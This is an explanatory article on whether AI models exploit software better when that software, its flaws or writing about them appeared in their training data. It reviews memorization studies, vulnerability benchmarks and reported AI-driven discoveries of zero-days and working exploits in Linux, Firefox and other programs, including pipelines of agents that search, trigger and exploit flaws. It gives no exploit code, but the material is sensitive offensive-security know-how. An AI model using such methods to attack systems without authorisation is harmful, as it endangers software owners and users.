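# Whether AI models exploit software better when it was in their training data

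## What it means for software to be in a model's training data

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can find security flaws in software and sometimes write working attacks that use them. Researchers disagree about whether this ability depends on exposure or is a general skill that carries over to code that wasn't in the model's training data. Exposure means how much of a program, its known flaws or writing about them was in that data. The answer matters to owners of private software, because secrecy protects their code better if the ability depends on exposure. It also matters to AI developers considering data filtering, which is the removal of chosen material from training data so that a model does not learn it.

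### How a model learns from code

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first and largest stage of training uses the pretraining corpus, a collection of text and code that often runs to trillions of tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a fragment of code). The training program feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability p of the token that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log p. Over many passages, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, programmers' habits and some stretches of text almost word for word.

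A trained model keeps only its weights and cannot consult the training corpus. Its success is called memorization when it depends on recalling particular training examples, and generalization when the case differs from anything in the training data. The two can produce the same output, since a model that correctly describes a flaw may be recalling an article or working through the code.

Public code is a substantial part of most corpora. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data in full, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one of its models was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages and 6.89% from code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Those 409 billion tokens of code came from a pool of 137 billion, so the average piece appeared in training about three times. Code made up about 17% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3, according to *Understanding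 Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025). Ordinary web pages contain code too. The corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes files from public repositories and pages containing code from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Developers include all this code mainly so that models can program. The code may also improve reasoning, and *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found such a gain. But *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) compared models of equal size trained on different mixtures of code and prose, and found that more code could hurt performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks. Even so, a developer worried about hacking would lose a lot by removing code altogether.

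### Four layers of exposure

"The model was trained on this software" can mean several things. Fernpack, an invented example, is a free library in the C programming language that unpacks compressed files. Its source code has been on GitHub since 2012, and thousands of products include it. In 2021 a researcher reported a vulnerability in it, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what it should not, and the maintainers issued a patch.

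The outermost layer of exposure is to Fernpack's programming language and to code that resembles Fernpack's. The amount of code varies a lot by language. The open code collection that *Olmix* (2026) tabulates has 31.3 billion tokens of Java, 18.0 billion of Python, 4.7 billion of C and 1.4 billion of Rust. A model has this layer of exposure for any program in a common language, including programs that nobody outside a company has read.

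The training data probably also includes Fernpack's own source code, because Fernpack is well known, but this isn't guaranteed, since developers filter what they collect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, developers kept only repositories with at least two "stars", GitHub's marks of approval. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open collection of code. It contains the latest version of each GitHub repository in an archive dated September 2023, along with bug reports, discussions of proposed changes, and documentation. It excludes code under "copyleft" licences, such as the Linux kernel's, which require derived works to carry the same terms. The date of collection also matters, because a copy of Fernpack from 2020 contains the flaw with nothing to mark it, while a copy from 2022 contains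 the repair.

The third layer is the record of the particular flaw. It usually includes a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a CVE is meant to identify each flaw uniquely and tie it to specific versions of the software. The entries are short. *MiST* (2026) counts 156,834 of them at an average of 152 tokens each, or 23.9 million tokens, which would be about four millionths of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. An example in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), for MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, gives the affected versions, one sentence on the consequence and some links, but no code. It also scored poorly on an automatic language filter, so a general-purpose corpus could easily lose such entries. The third layer also includes patches, researchers' write-ups and published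 attacks, which contain far more information.

The fourth layer is general security writing, such as textbooks, tutorials, conference talks and accounts of flaws in other programs, none of which needs to mention Fernpack. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens and picked out about 89.8 billion, roughly 0.6%, as candidate security text. They wanted the text for cyber training, which means deliberately training a model on security tasks, as distinct from whatever it picks up from software in its corpus.

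An N-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed and usually patched, while a zero-day is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A model may be familiar with the code that contains a zero-day. For example, if a model finds a new flaw in Fernpack, its training data held no record of that flaw but may have included the faulty lines several times.

| Layer of exposure | Fernpack's 2021 flaw | A zero-day in Fernpack | A zero-day in a private program |
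|---|---|---|---|
| Language and similar code | Likely present | Likely present | Likely present |
| The program's own source | Likely present | Likely present | Absent |
| Record of the flaw | Likely present | Absent | Absent |
| General security writing | Likely present | Likely present | Likely present |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table's categories. A new flaw in Fernpack may closely resemble one that the maintainers fixed years earlier, and the record of the old flaw then helps the model. Private programs often contain open-source components.

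### Three stages of skill, and how researchers score them

An attack on Fernpack would involve finding a vulnerability, proving it is real, and building an exploit. The proof is usually a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the vulnerability, often by crashing the program. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain control or access.

Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than using it to cause a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the heavily defended engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Each model worked as an agent, using tools to run code and read the results, for up to 300 turns. Lee and Brumley divided the task into 16 checkable achievements, from running the faulty lines to taking full control. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes.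 Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran code of its own choosing, and it did so on a single flaw and only with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Lee and Brumley gave every model a description of the flaw and the patch, so they did not test whether the models could find the flaw. The models therefore had part of the third layer whether or not it was in their training data, and most of them still could not build an exploit.

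Exposure to software in training could help a model more at some stages of exploitation than at others. A CVE entry for Fernpack helps locate the flaw, a published proof of concept shows how to trigger the crash, and only a published exploit shows how to carry out the attack. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't clearly separate these stages. Lee and Brumley object that existing benchmarks treat a crash as success, while *POMA* (2026) criticises current ones for scoring mainly the finished exploit. Each criticism applies to some benchmarks, so a score means little unless the reader knows which stage it measures.

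For crashes and exploits, researchers can usually run the model's output and count successes. Finding is harder to score, because a model can raise false alarms. Take 100 functions (small units of code) from Fernpack, of which ten are vulnerable, and a model that flags eight, six of them correctly:

- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged: 6/10 = 0.60.
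- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67.

Accuracy would mislead here, because a model that flagged nothing would classify 90 functions in 100 correctly. F1 can also mislead. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a model with no skill that flags every function has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and the same F1 of 0.67. F1 scores from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless the share of vulnerable code is similar in both.

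### What outsiders can find out about exposure

When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it. The makers of The Stack offer a tool that lets programmers check whether their code is in it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data in about 4.5 seconds per response.

Such searches can also detect contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, which can inflate scores. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. Software flagged possible duplicates, and a team of eight checked them by hand and confirmed only 28%. On average, 4.8% of the items in the Python benchmarks had leaked, but for QuixBugs, a set of small faulty programs, the figure was 100%. The search looked only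 for copies and close equivalents, so it would have missed an article explaining an answer.

The most direct evidence about vulnerable code comes from *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025). They took the most heavily cleaned edition of The Stack v2, with 87 million distinct files, and looked up each file in World of Code, an archive of the change history of nearly all public projects. They then searched for later versions whose change notes mentioned a CVE number. They found such versions for 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, and the notes named 6,947 different CVEs. The count is rough because programmers often fix flaws without citing a CVE, and a change that cites one may also touch harmless files.

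Old flaws survive in a collection of recent snapshots largely because programmers copy code. If another project copied Fernpack in 2019 and never updated it, the collection may hold both the repaired version from Fernpack's own repository and the faulty version from the copy. Copying also gets code past licence filters. Jahanshahi and Mockus found hundreds of thousands of files that had begun in projects with restrictive licences. A stale copy gives a model second-layer exposure, which is faulty code without a label. Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed that such code affects what models write but did not test this, and they did not study whether it helps a model find flaws.

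For the strongest commercial models, nobody outside the company can run such a search. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require them to disclose specific works or the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top range on the form. It mentions software code, Common Crawl, datasets available through GitHub, and open-source software that Anthropic's own crawler collected, but it names no repositories. One can reasonably infer that the training data included a library as famous as Fernpack, but not which version, or whether it also included the write-up of the 2021 flaw.

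Other companies disclose little more. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers that used Common Crawl did not state which edition, and none identified the websites it had crawled. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, gave the Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Even the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, can be imprecise. Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5 gives it as May 2026, while the public summary mentions some data from as late as July.

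Researchers who study closed models therefore use other ways to infer whether a model saw a piece of software in training. Some test the model on unpublished code, which should be missing from its training data. Others compare its performance on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Others alter familiar code, for instance by renaming variables or functions, and see whether the model's score falls.

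## The case that exploit skill depends on exposure

Dozono, Engesser and colleagues argue in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* that the leading models learn from a great deal of open-source code, and probably also from the blog posts, tutorials and vulnerability reports about it. Companies, by contrast, keep their own code and most of their security records private. A model may therefore have a "head start" on open-source software, because its weights already encode some of the relevant patterns. Dozono and colleagues found lower scores on one company's private code.

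The same concern applies to research on attacks. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) lists memorization as the main threat to the internal validity of its results. Many of the CVEs it tests predate the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents may have used memorized exploit patterns.

The strongest version of this view is that models can reason about code, but only slowly and unreliably when the program is unfamiliar, and that much of the skill in published results is knowledge from training. If so, scores on famous software would overstate what the same model could do to a private program.

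### Three ways exposure could help

The simplest mechanism is recall of a known flaw, such as the one reported in Fernpack in 2021. Recall helps mainly with N-days.

Familiarity with the codebase could help even with a zero-day. A model that was trained on Fernpack's source several times may have learned which source file parses the headers of compressed files, what the maintainers call their memory functions, and which checks they expect other code to have made already. With a private program, it would have to work all of this out.

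The broadest mechanism is knowledge of languages and libraries. Models have seen so much C that they know its syntax, its standard functions and the mistakes programmers usually make in it. That knowledge also helps with private programs written in C, but not with a language or library that a company invented for its own use.

### Counting facts and numbers

The best evidence that success rises with repetition comes from older studies of open models, whose training data researchers could search. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of many trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents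 and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. To test whether the documents affect accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus, deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

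Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked at arithmetic, where the frequency of a number should make no difference to a model that has learned the method. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the corpus behind an open model called GPT-J, and defined a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

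With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right on average, and Δ was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and Δ was 16.8 points. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the model was nearly perfect and Δ was close to zero. Frequency mattered least where the model had mastered the method. But when GPT-J had to infer the operation from examples, Δ grew as accuracy rose. These results are correlations, and some of the effect may arise because round numbers are both common and easy to multiply.

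Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and neither involved code. But they establish that exposure can be a matter of degree, and Kandpal and colleagues' retraining shows that exposure can cause success, not just correlate with it.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

GitHub projects keep public lists of bug reports and requests, called issues. In SWE-Bench, a widely used benchmark, a model gets an issue and the project's code and must write a fix. SWE-Bench Verified is a hand-checked set of 500 of these tasks from 12 Python projects.

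In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The projects averaged more than 700 files, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix had changed. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76%. It still scored 70% when Liang and colleagues excluded issues that quoted a file path or a line that gave it away.

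When the same test was run on 245 tasks from seven projects outside SWE-Bench, the best score was 53% according to the paper's text and 56% according to its chart. On 75 tasks from eleven C# projects, where the projects and issues were of similar size, the models scored between 20% and 36%.

Liang and colleagues ran two more tests for word-for-word memory. In the first, they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real fix on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 13.9% on the outside projects. In the second, they showed the same model only the lines before a faulty passage, and it reproduced at least one corrected passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks.

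The drop from 76% is poor evidence about unfamiliar code, because the outside projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are among the best-known Python projects. The drop more likely means that the models had seen the SWE-Bench issues and their fixes, which corresponds in security to remembering a CVE and its patch. o3's performance on the outside projects is better evidence of familiarity with a codebase. Even without the revealing issues, it named the right file 47% of the time, which would be hard without some knowledge of how those projects are laid out. The C# projects may be a closer match for unfamiliar code, but they also differ in language.

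In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents read the code but disguised it. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote some passages, without altering what the program did. Success on SWE-Bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming lowered success more than any other single change. For the two models they analysed in detail, agents spent more than 80% of their additional steps on the disguised code exploring the project. In one task from Django, a well-known web framework, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same fix.

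New names can confuse a reader who has never seen the old ones, so the drop might have nothing to do with memory. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, but with so few solved, a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. Still, the agent had to read 22% more text, and its workload grew most in old, widely used projects, as one would expect if familiarity had been saving it effort.

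### Rare languages and unfamiliar libraries

Two language models wrote valid calls to library functions more often when those functions were more common in public code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, wrote 622 short tasks, each requiring a call to a particular function of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, the open code collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a valid call 93.66% of the time for functions with more than 100 appearances, 78.67% for those with 11 to 100, and 38.58% for those with ten or fewer. For StarCoder2-15B, which was trained on The Stack v2, the figures were 88.78%, 57.33% and 24.72%.

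For whole languages the relationship is less smooth. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same problems in nine languages. The average success rate was 79% in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with very little public code. The scores of OpenAI's o3-mini on the hardest problems show where the drop comes:

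| Language | Public GitHub repositories | o3-mini, hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% |

o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Python, though Haskell has less than a hundredth as many repositories. Resemblance to a common language also seems to matter. In 11 of 12 comparisons the models did better in Lua than in R, which has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps. Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were basic syntax errors. Further training on 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, tiny amounts compared with a pretraining corpus, raised scores on the hard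 problems from at most 1% to about 15%, and a refined version of the method raised them above 25%.

If security work follows the same pattern, this mechanism gives most private software little protection, because companies mostly write it in languages that models know well. The exceptions would be software that uses in-house languages or perhaps in-house libraries.

The most dramatic support for the exposure view at first seemed to come from esoteric programming languages, which are deliberately awkward to use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in five of them, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but no more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even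 with the documentation in the prompt. These languages would be hard for anyone, so the scarcity of example code wasn't the only obstacle.

The low scores seem to have come from the set-up, which allowed at most five rounds of feedback. A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents a workspace where they could run programs as often as they liked. Across four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker agents did much worse, down to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5.

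Even so, the best agents relied on a familiar language, often writing a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Those scores are still well above any in the earlier study. So the agents could learn a good deal about an unfamiliar language by trial and error, but they did far better when they could write Python instead.

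How much worse a model performs in a language missing from its training data also depends on the task. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns FORM, a specialist language for manipulating algebraic expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on a test set that required FORM's own idioms. But one of those models, GLM-5.2, completed 40.6% of another set, whose problems were closer to general programming.

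### From recall to exploitation

Many of these tests were closed-book, so the model had to produce a fact, a file path or a function call from memory, whereas an agent attacking open-source software can read the code. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. On 66 bugs, GPT-5.4 named the faulty file 76.0% of the time when it could read the code, and never when it had only the project's name and the issue's number. Agents also did not do noticeably better on older bugs, which had been public for longer. However, an issue number is a much weaker prompt than the full issue text that Liang and colleagues supplied, so GPT-5.4 might have recalled some of the files if given a fuller description.

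Documentation can also make up for missing exposure. Jain and colleagues found that the share of valid calls from a small version of StarCoder2 rose from 41.80% to 86.82% when they put the correct function's specification in the prompt. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) reports a similar result for unfamiliar functions from 21 libraries. Given usage examples and a description of each function's inputs and outputs, models performed nearly as well as they did with full information. But accuracy fell when the information came from a search over many functions, even if the search found the right one.

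That last result suggests that a defender of the exposure view might reply that an agent looking for an unknown flaw in a million lines still has to choose which parts to read, even when all the code is available. Chen and colleagues found that disguising a project raised the amount of text one model read per task from about 1.0 million tokens to 3.7 million. With a fixed budget, an agent that already knows the project can examine more of it closely. On this argument, familiarity should help most with finding vulnerabilities and least with building an exploit for a flaw that someone has already pointed out.

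The little direct evidence on exploit-building fits that. Lee and Brumley looked for memorization in their tests on V8, the Chrome engine, where the flaws were public and write-ups existed. The agents that reliably got furthest read the patch, worked out what it affected and built from there, rather than reproducing a known proof of concept word for word. They drew on more general knowledge from training, such as patterns typical of a class of bug. This is evidence against recall of the particular flaw, but the agents still depended on general security writing. V8 is also famous enough that a model may know its code well without copying from it.

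*SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly found that agents' successful solutions to ordinary software tasks did not look like copies of the originals. The agents may still have remembered subtler things, such as which file to open. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified because of concern about memorization.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have counted how often programs occur in an open corpus and compared those counts with models' success at exploiting them. Such a study would be the most direct test of the exposure view, and much of what it needs already exists. Jain and colleagues counted library functions in The Stack v2, and Jahanshahi and Mockus found thousands of files there with known vulnerabilities, but neither team tested whether models could exploit software.

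Such a study would need to measure exposure to a program's source code separately from exposure to records of its flaws, to distinguish familiarity with the code from recall of known flaws. It would also need to account for popularity. Security researchers examine widely used programs more closely and may have already removed the easy flaws, so a program could be common in a model's training data and still be hard for the model to attack. A simple correlation between exposure and exploit success might therefore hide a real effect.

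The strongest models' training corpora are closed, but counts from an open corpus might serve as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that they largely agreed on which trivia questions had the most supporting documents, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). Corpora may differ more in their source code, particularly if model developers filter it by licence or popularity.

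Retraining would give a firmer answer. Researchers would remove some programs and everything written about them from a training corpus, train a new model on the rest, and compare its success at exploiting those programs with that of a model trained on the full corpus. Kandpal and colleagues were able to do this with a small model because small models can answer trivia questions. An experiment on exploits would cost far more because both models would have to be capable enough to succeed at least some of the time.

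## The case that exploit skill carries over to new software

People who think exploit skill carries over to new software can accept most of the findings about trivia, library functions and file names, because an agent that can read its target's code needs to recall less. It needs to have learned in training what kinds of mistakes programmers make, and how to read and run code well enough to find one in unfamiliar software. On this view, two of the four layers of exposure, similar code and general security writing, are enough, so a model could break into Fernpack without having seen it or read about its 2021 flaw.

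### New flaws of old kinds

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that a commonly criticized trait of language models, that they lack creativity and mostly reflect their training data, can be a strength in some security work. Most flaws that people discover each year are variants of known patterns, and new classes of flaw are uncommon. Human researchers therefore often look for new instances of known types, which can require matching patterns across a huge amount of code.

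Suppose Fernpack reads a length from the start of a file and copies that many bytes into a fixed-size space in memory, without checking that they fit. C programmers have made this mistake for decades, and many textbooks and CVE entries describe it. A model that learned the pattern from a mail server and a music player may recognize it in Fernpack, even though the file format, the names and the purpose of the code are different. This is a limited form of generalization, since only the program is new.

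Anthropic's researchers say much the same about attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's success partly to its "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They write that its exploits used well-known techniques, even where the flaws and the way it combined them were new. They add that most human attackers also reuse known types of flaw.

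So both sides think training data matters but disagree about which data. If the variant argument is right, a company gains little protection from keeping its code out of training data, because the model can learn the relevant mistakes from other people's programs.

The argument is weaker for flaws that depend on what a particular program is supposed to do. A payment system might let the wrong employee approve a transfer, for example, without misusing memory or breaking any general rule of programming. CSET lists complex business logic among the things automated tools find difficult. But Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws of this kind, including ways around login checks, because it could infer what code was meant to do. It can do that for a login function in any program. Rules peculiar to one company would be harder to infer, and a model might need documents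 it had never seen in training.

### Reading and running the program

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check, repeating this as needed. It sometimes added code to display what was happening inside the program. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a proof of concept. A second agent reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

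The researchers also had to decide where to look for flaws, and familiarity with a codebase might help most at this step. They asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes data from the internet would get a 5. Agents then worked through the files in order of rating, each on a different file. A model can rate files this way in a program it has never seen, but it has to read the whole program once. The projects here were well known, though, so memory may have improved the ratings.

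Running the program lets the agent discard wrong guesses. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects memory misuse as it happens, so an agent can check its own reports of memory flaws without a human expert. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found with this kind of check, and all of them were real.

Some of what an attacker needs to know isn't in the source code. CSET points out that certain defences take effect only while a program is running, so a model may have to observe the running program before it can build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, a free operating system. They might have concluded from the source code that a standard defence made one flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit the flaw revealed that the defence didn't apply there, so even perfect recall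 of FreeBSD's source would not have been enough to show this.

Feedback from a running program can also guide a long search. OpenAI describes how engineers at Trail of Bits, a security firm, used its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to set up fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The system tracked which parts of the code the inputs had reached and aimed new inputs at the rest. The engineers set the goals and refined the prompts. The work took less than a day, and they estimated it would take at least several weeks by hand. The same team put the variant argument into practice by building a reusable system for finding variants of known vulnerabilities.

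A model can sometimes find a new vulnerability just by reading code. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes how he used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. The model had no tools and could not run anything. But Heelan was already auditing that part of the kernel, so he had done much of the work of choosing where to look.

### What three companies found

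Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days, flaws that nobody has recorded, as their main test because a model can't find them by recalling a record of them. When they had asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published accounts of how to exploit them, which made it hard to tell skill from memory.

By April 2026 the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported finding them in every major operating system and web browser. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles much of the world's online video. Researchers had already fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that whole papers discuss how to do it. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and built a complete exploit for it with no human help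 after the first request. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. It did build exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, and nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws.

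Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check the reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic sent the most severe vulnerabilities for review first, so these rates may not hold for the thousands of others. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities by then. For some of the unpatched ones, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which would later let anyone confirm that the company had those reports in April.

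Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, reviewed some kernel flaws that AI had found. It would rate one, a flaw in a file-sharing service, as low severity in its own products, and it concluded that another had no meaningful exploit.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 and opened a public register of discovered vulnerabilities. The register lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.ai found the vulnerabilities together with Chinese security teams and that experts reviewed them.

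The total is hard to credit to one model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes the finds to Z.ai's "GLM models", in the plural. noze examined the register on 18 August and reports in *GLM-5.3* that one security company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of the entries, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University another 325. How much these teams guided the models matters a lot, because a human expert who knows a program can supply the familiarity that the model lacks. Only 53 entries were public at that point, and outsiders could not yet examine the other 2,383, which were under embargo. The reports also differ on severity, with noze describing 1,097 of the flaws as critical or high and SC Media describing the same number as medium to high.

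OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a November 2026 effort, focused on the Linux kernel, in which a system found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that could each give an ordinary user full control of a machine. One run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. Leong (2026) outlines the stages in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. "Scout" agents searched millions of lines of code for promising areas, and "analyst" agents read those areas closely and flagged suspicious logic. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and succeeded with 1,724. A last group tried to build exploits that worked against modern defences, and succeeded for 948 of the 1,724, or 55%.

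The count of 948 exploits is better established than most of the others, because it is clear whether an exploit gives the user full control of the test machine. Human researchers also reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported vulnerabilities and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). OpenAI counted at least ten previously unknown techniques among the exploits. If that is right, the model did somewhat more than apply old methods to new flaws, though ten techniques among 948 exploits is consistent with the claim that most of this work is variation.

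The model behind the system, GPT-6 Cyber, also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, classified all 81 as high severity and began releasing fixes soon after receiving them.

### Linux flaws already under discussion

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reported that a third of OpenAI's Linux flaws were being publicly discussed. If that share applies to the 948 exploited flaws, 316 were under discussion and 632 were not. If it applies to all 1,724, about 575 were under discussion and about 1,150 were not.

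These flaws weren't strictly zero-days, so the totals overstate how many previously unknown flaws the system found. They may also overstate the model's ability to generalize. Kernel developers discuss bugs on public mailing lists, which web crawlers can collect, so the model may have seen discussions from before its knowledge cutoff in training and recalled them. If the discussion of a flaw began after the cutoff, finding that flaw from the code would be as good a test of generalization as finding a true zero-day, provided that the agents could not look the discussion up.

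Recent discussion is a plausible explanation for many of the cases, because so many people were searching the kernel with AI in 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release had risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000. With that many people searching the same code, some are bound to find the same flaws at about the same time.

The overlap weakens an assumption behind the zero-day test. Carlini and colleagues write that they can be certain a zero-day was not in the training corpus. That holds only if the flaw was unknown, and a flaw without a CVE may still have appeared in a public bug report. Researchers who count zero-days as evidence against memorization therefore need to search for earlier discussion of each one and check whether it predates the training cutoff. Even if they excluded a third of the Linux flaws, hundreds of exploited ones would remain.

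### The objection from famous targets

Linux, Firefox, OpenBSD and FFmpeg are among the most copied and discussed programs, so models have probably trained on their source code many times, in many versions, along with years of discussion about how they work. These discoveries are therefore good evidence that models generalize to new flaws, but much weaker evidence that they generalize to code they have never seen. The age of some flaws makes finding them impressive, but it also means that the faulty lines were public for decades.

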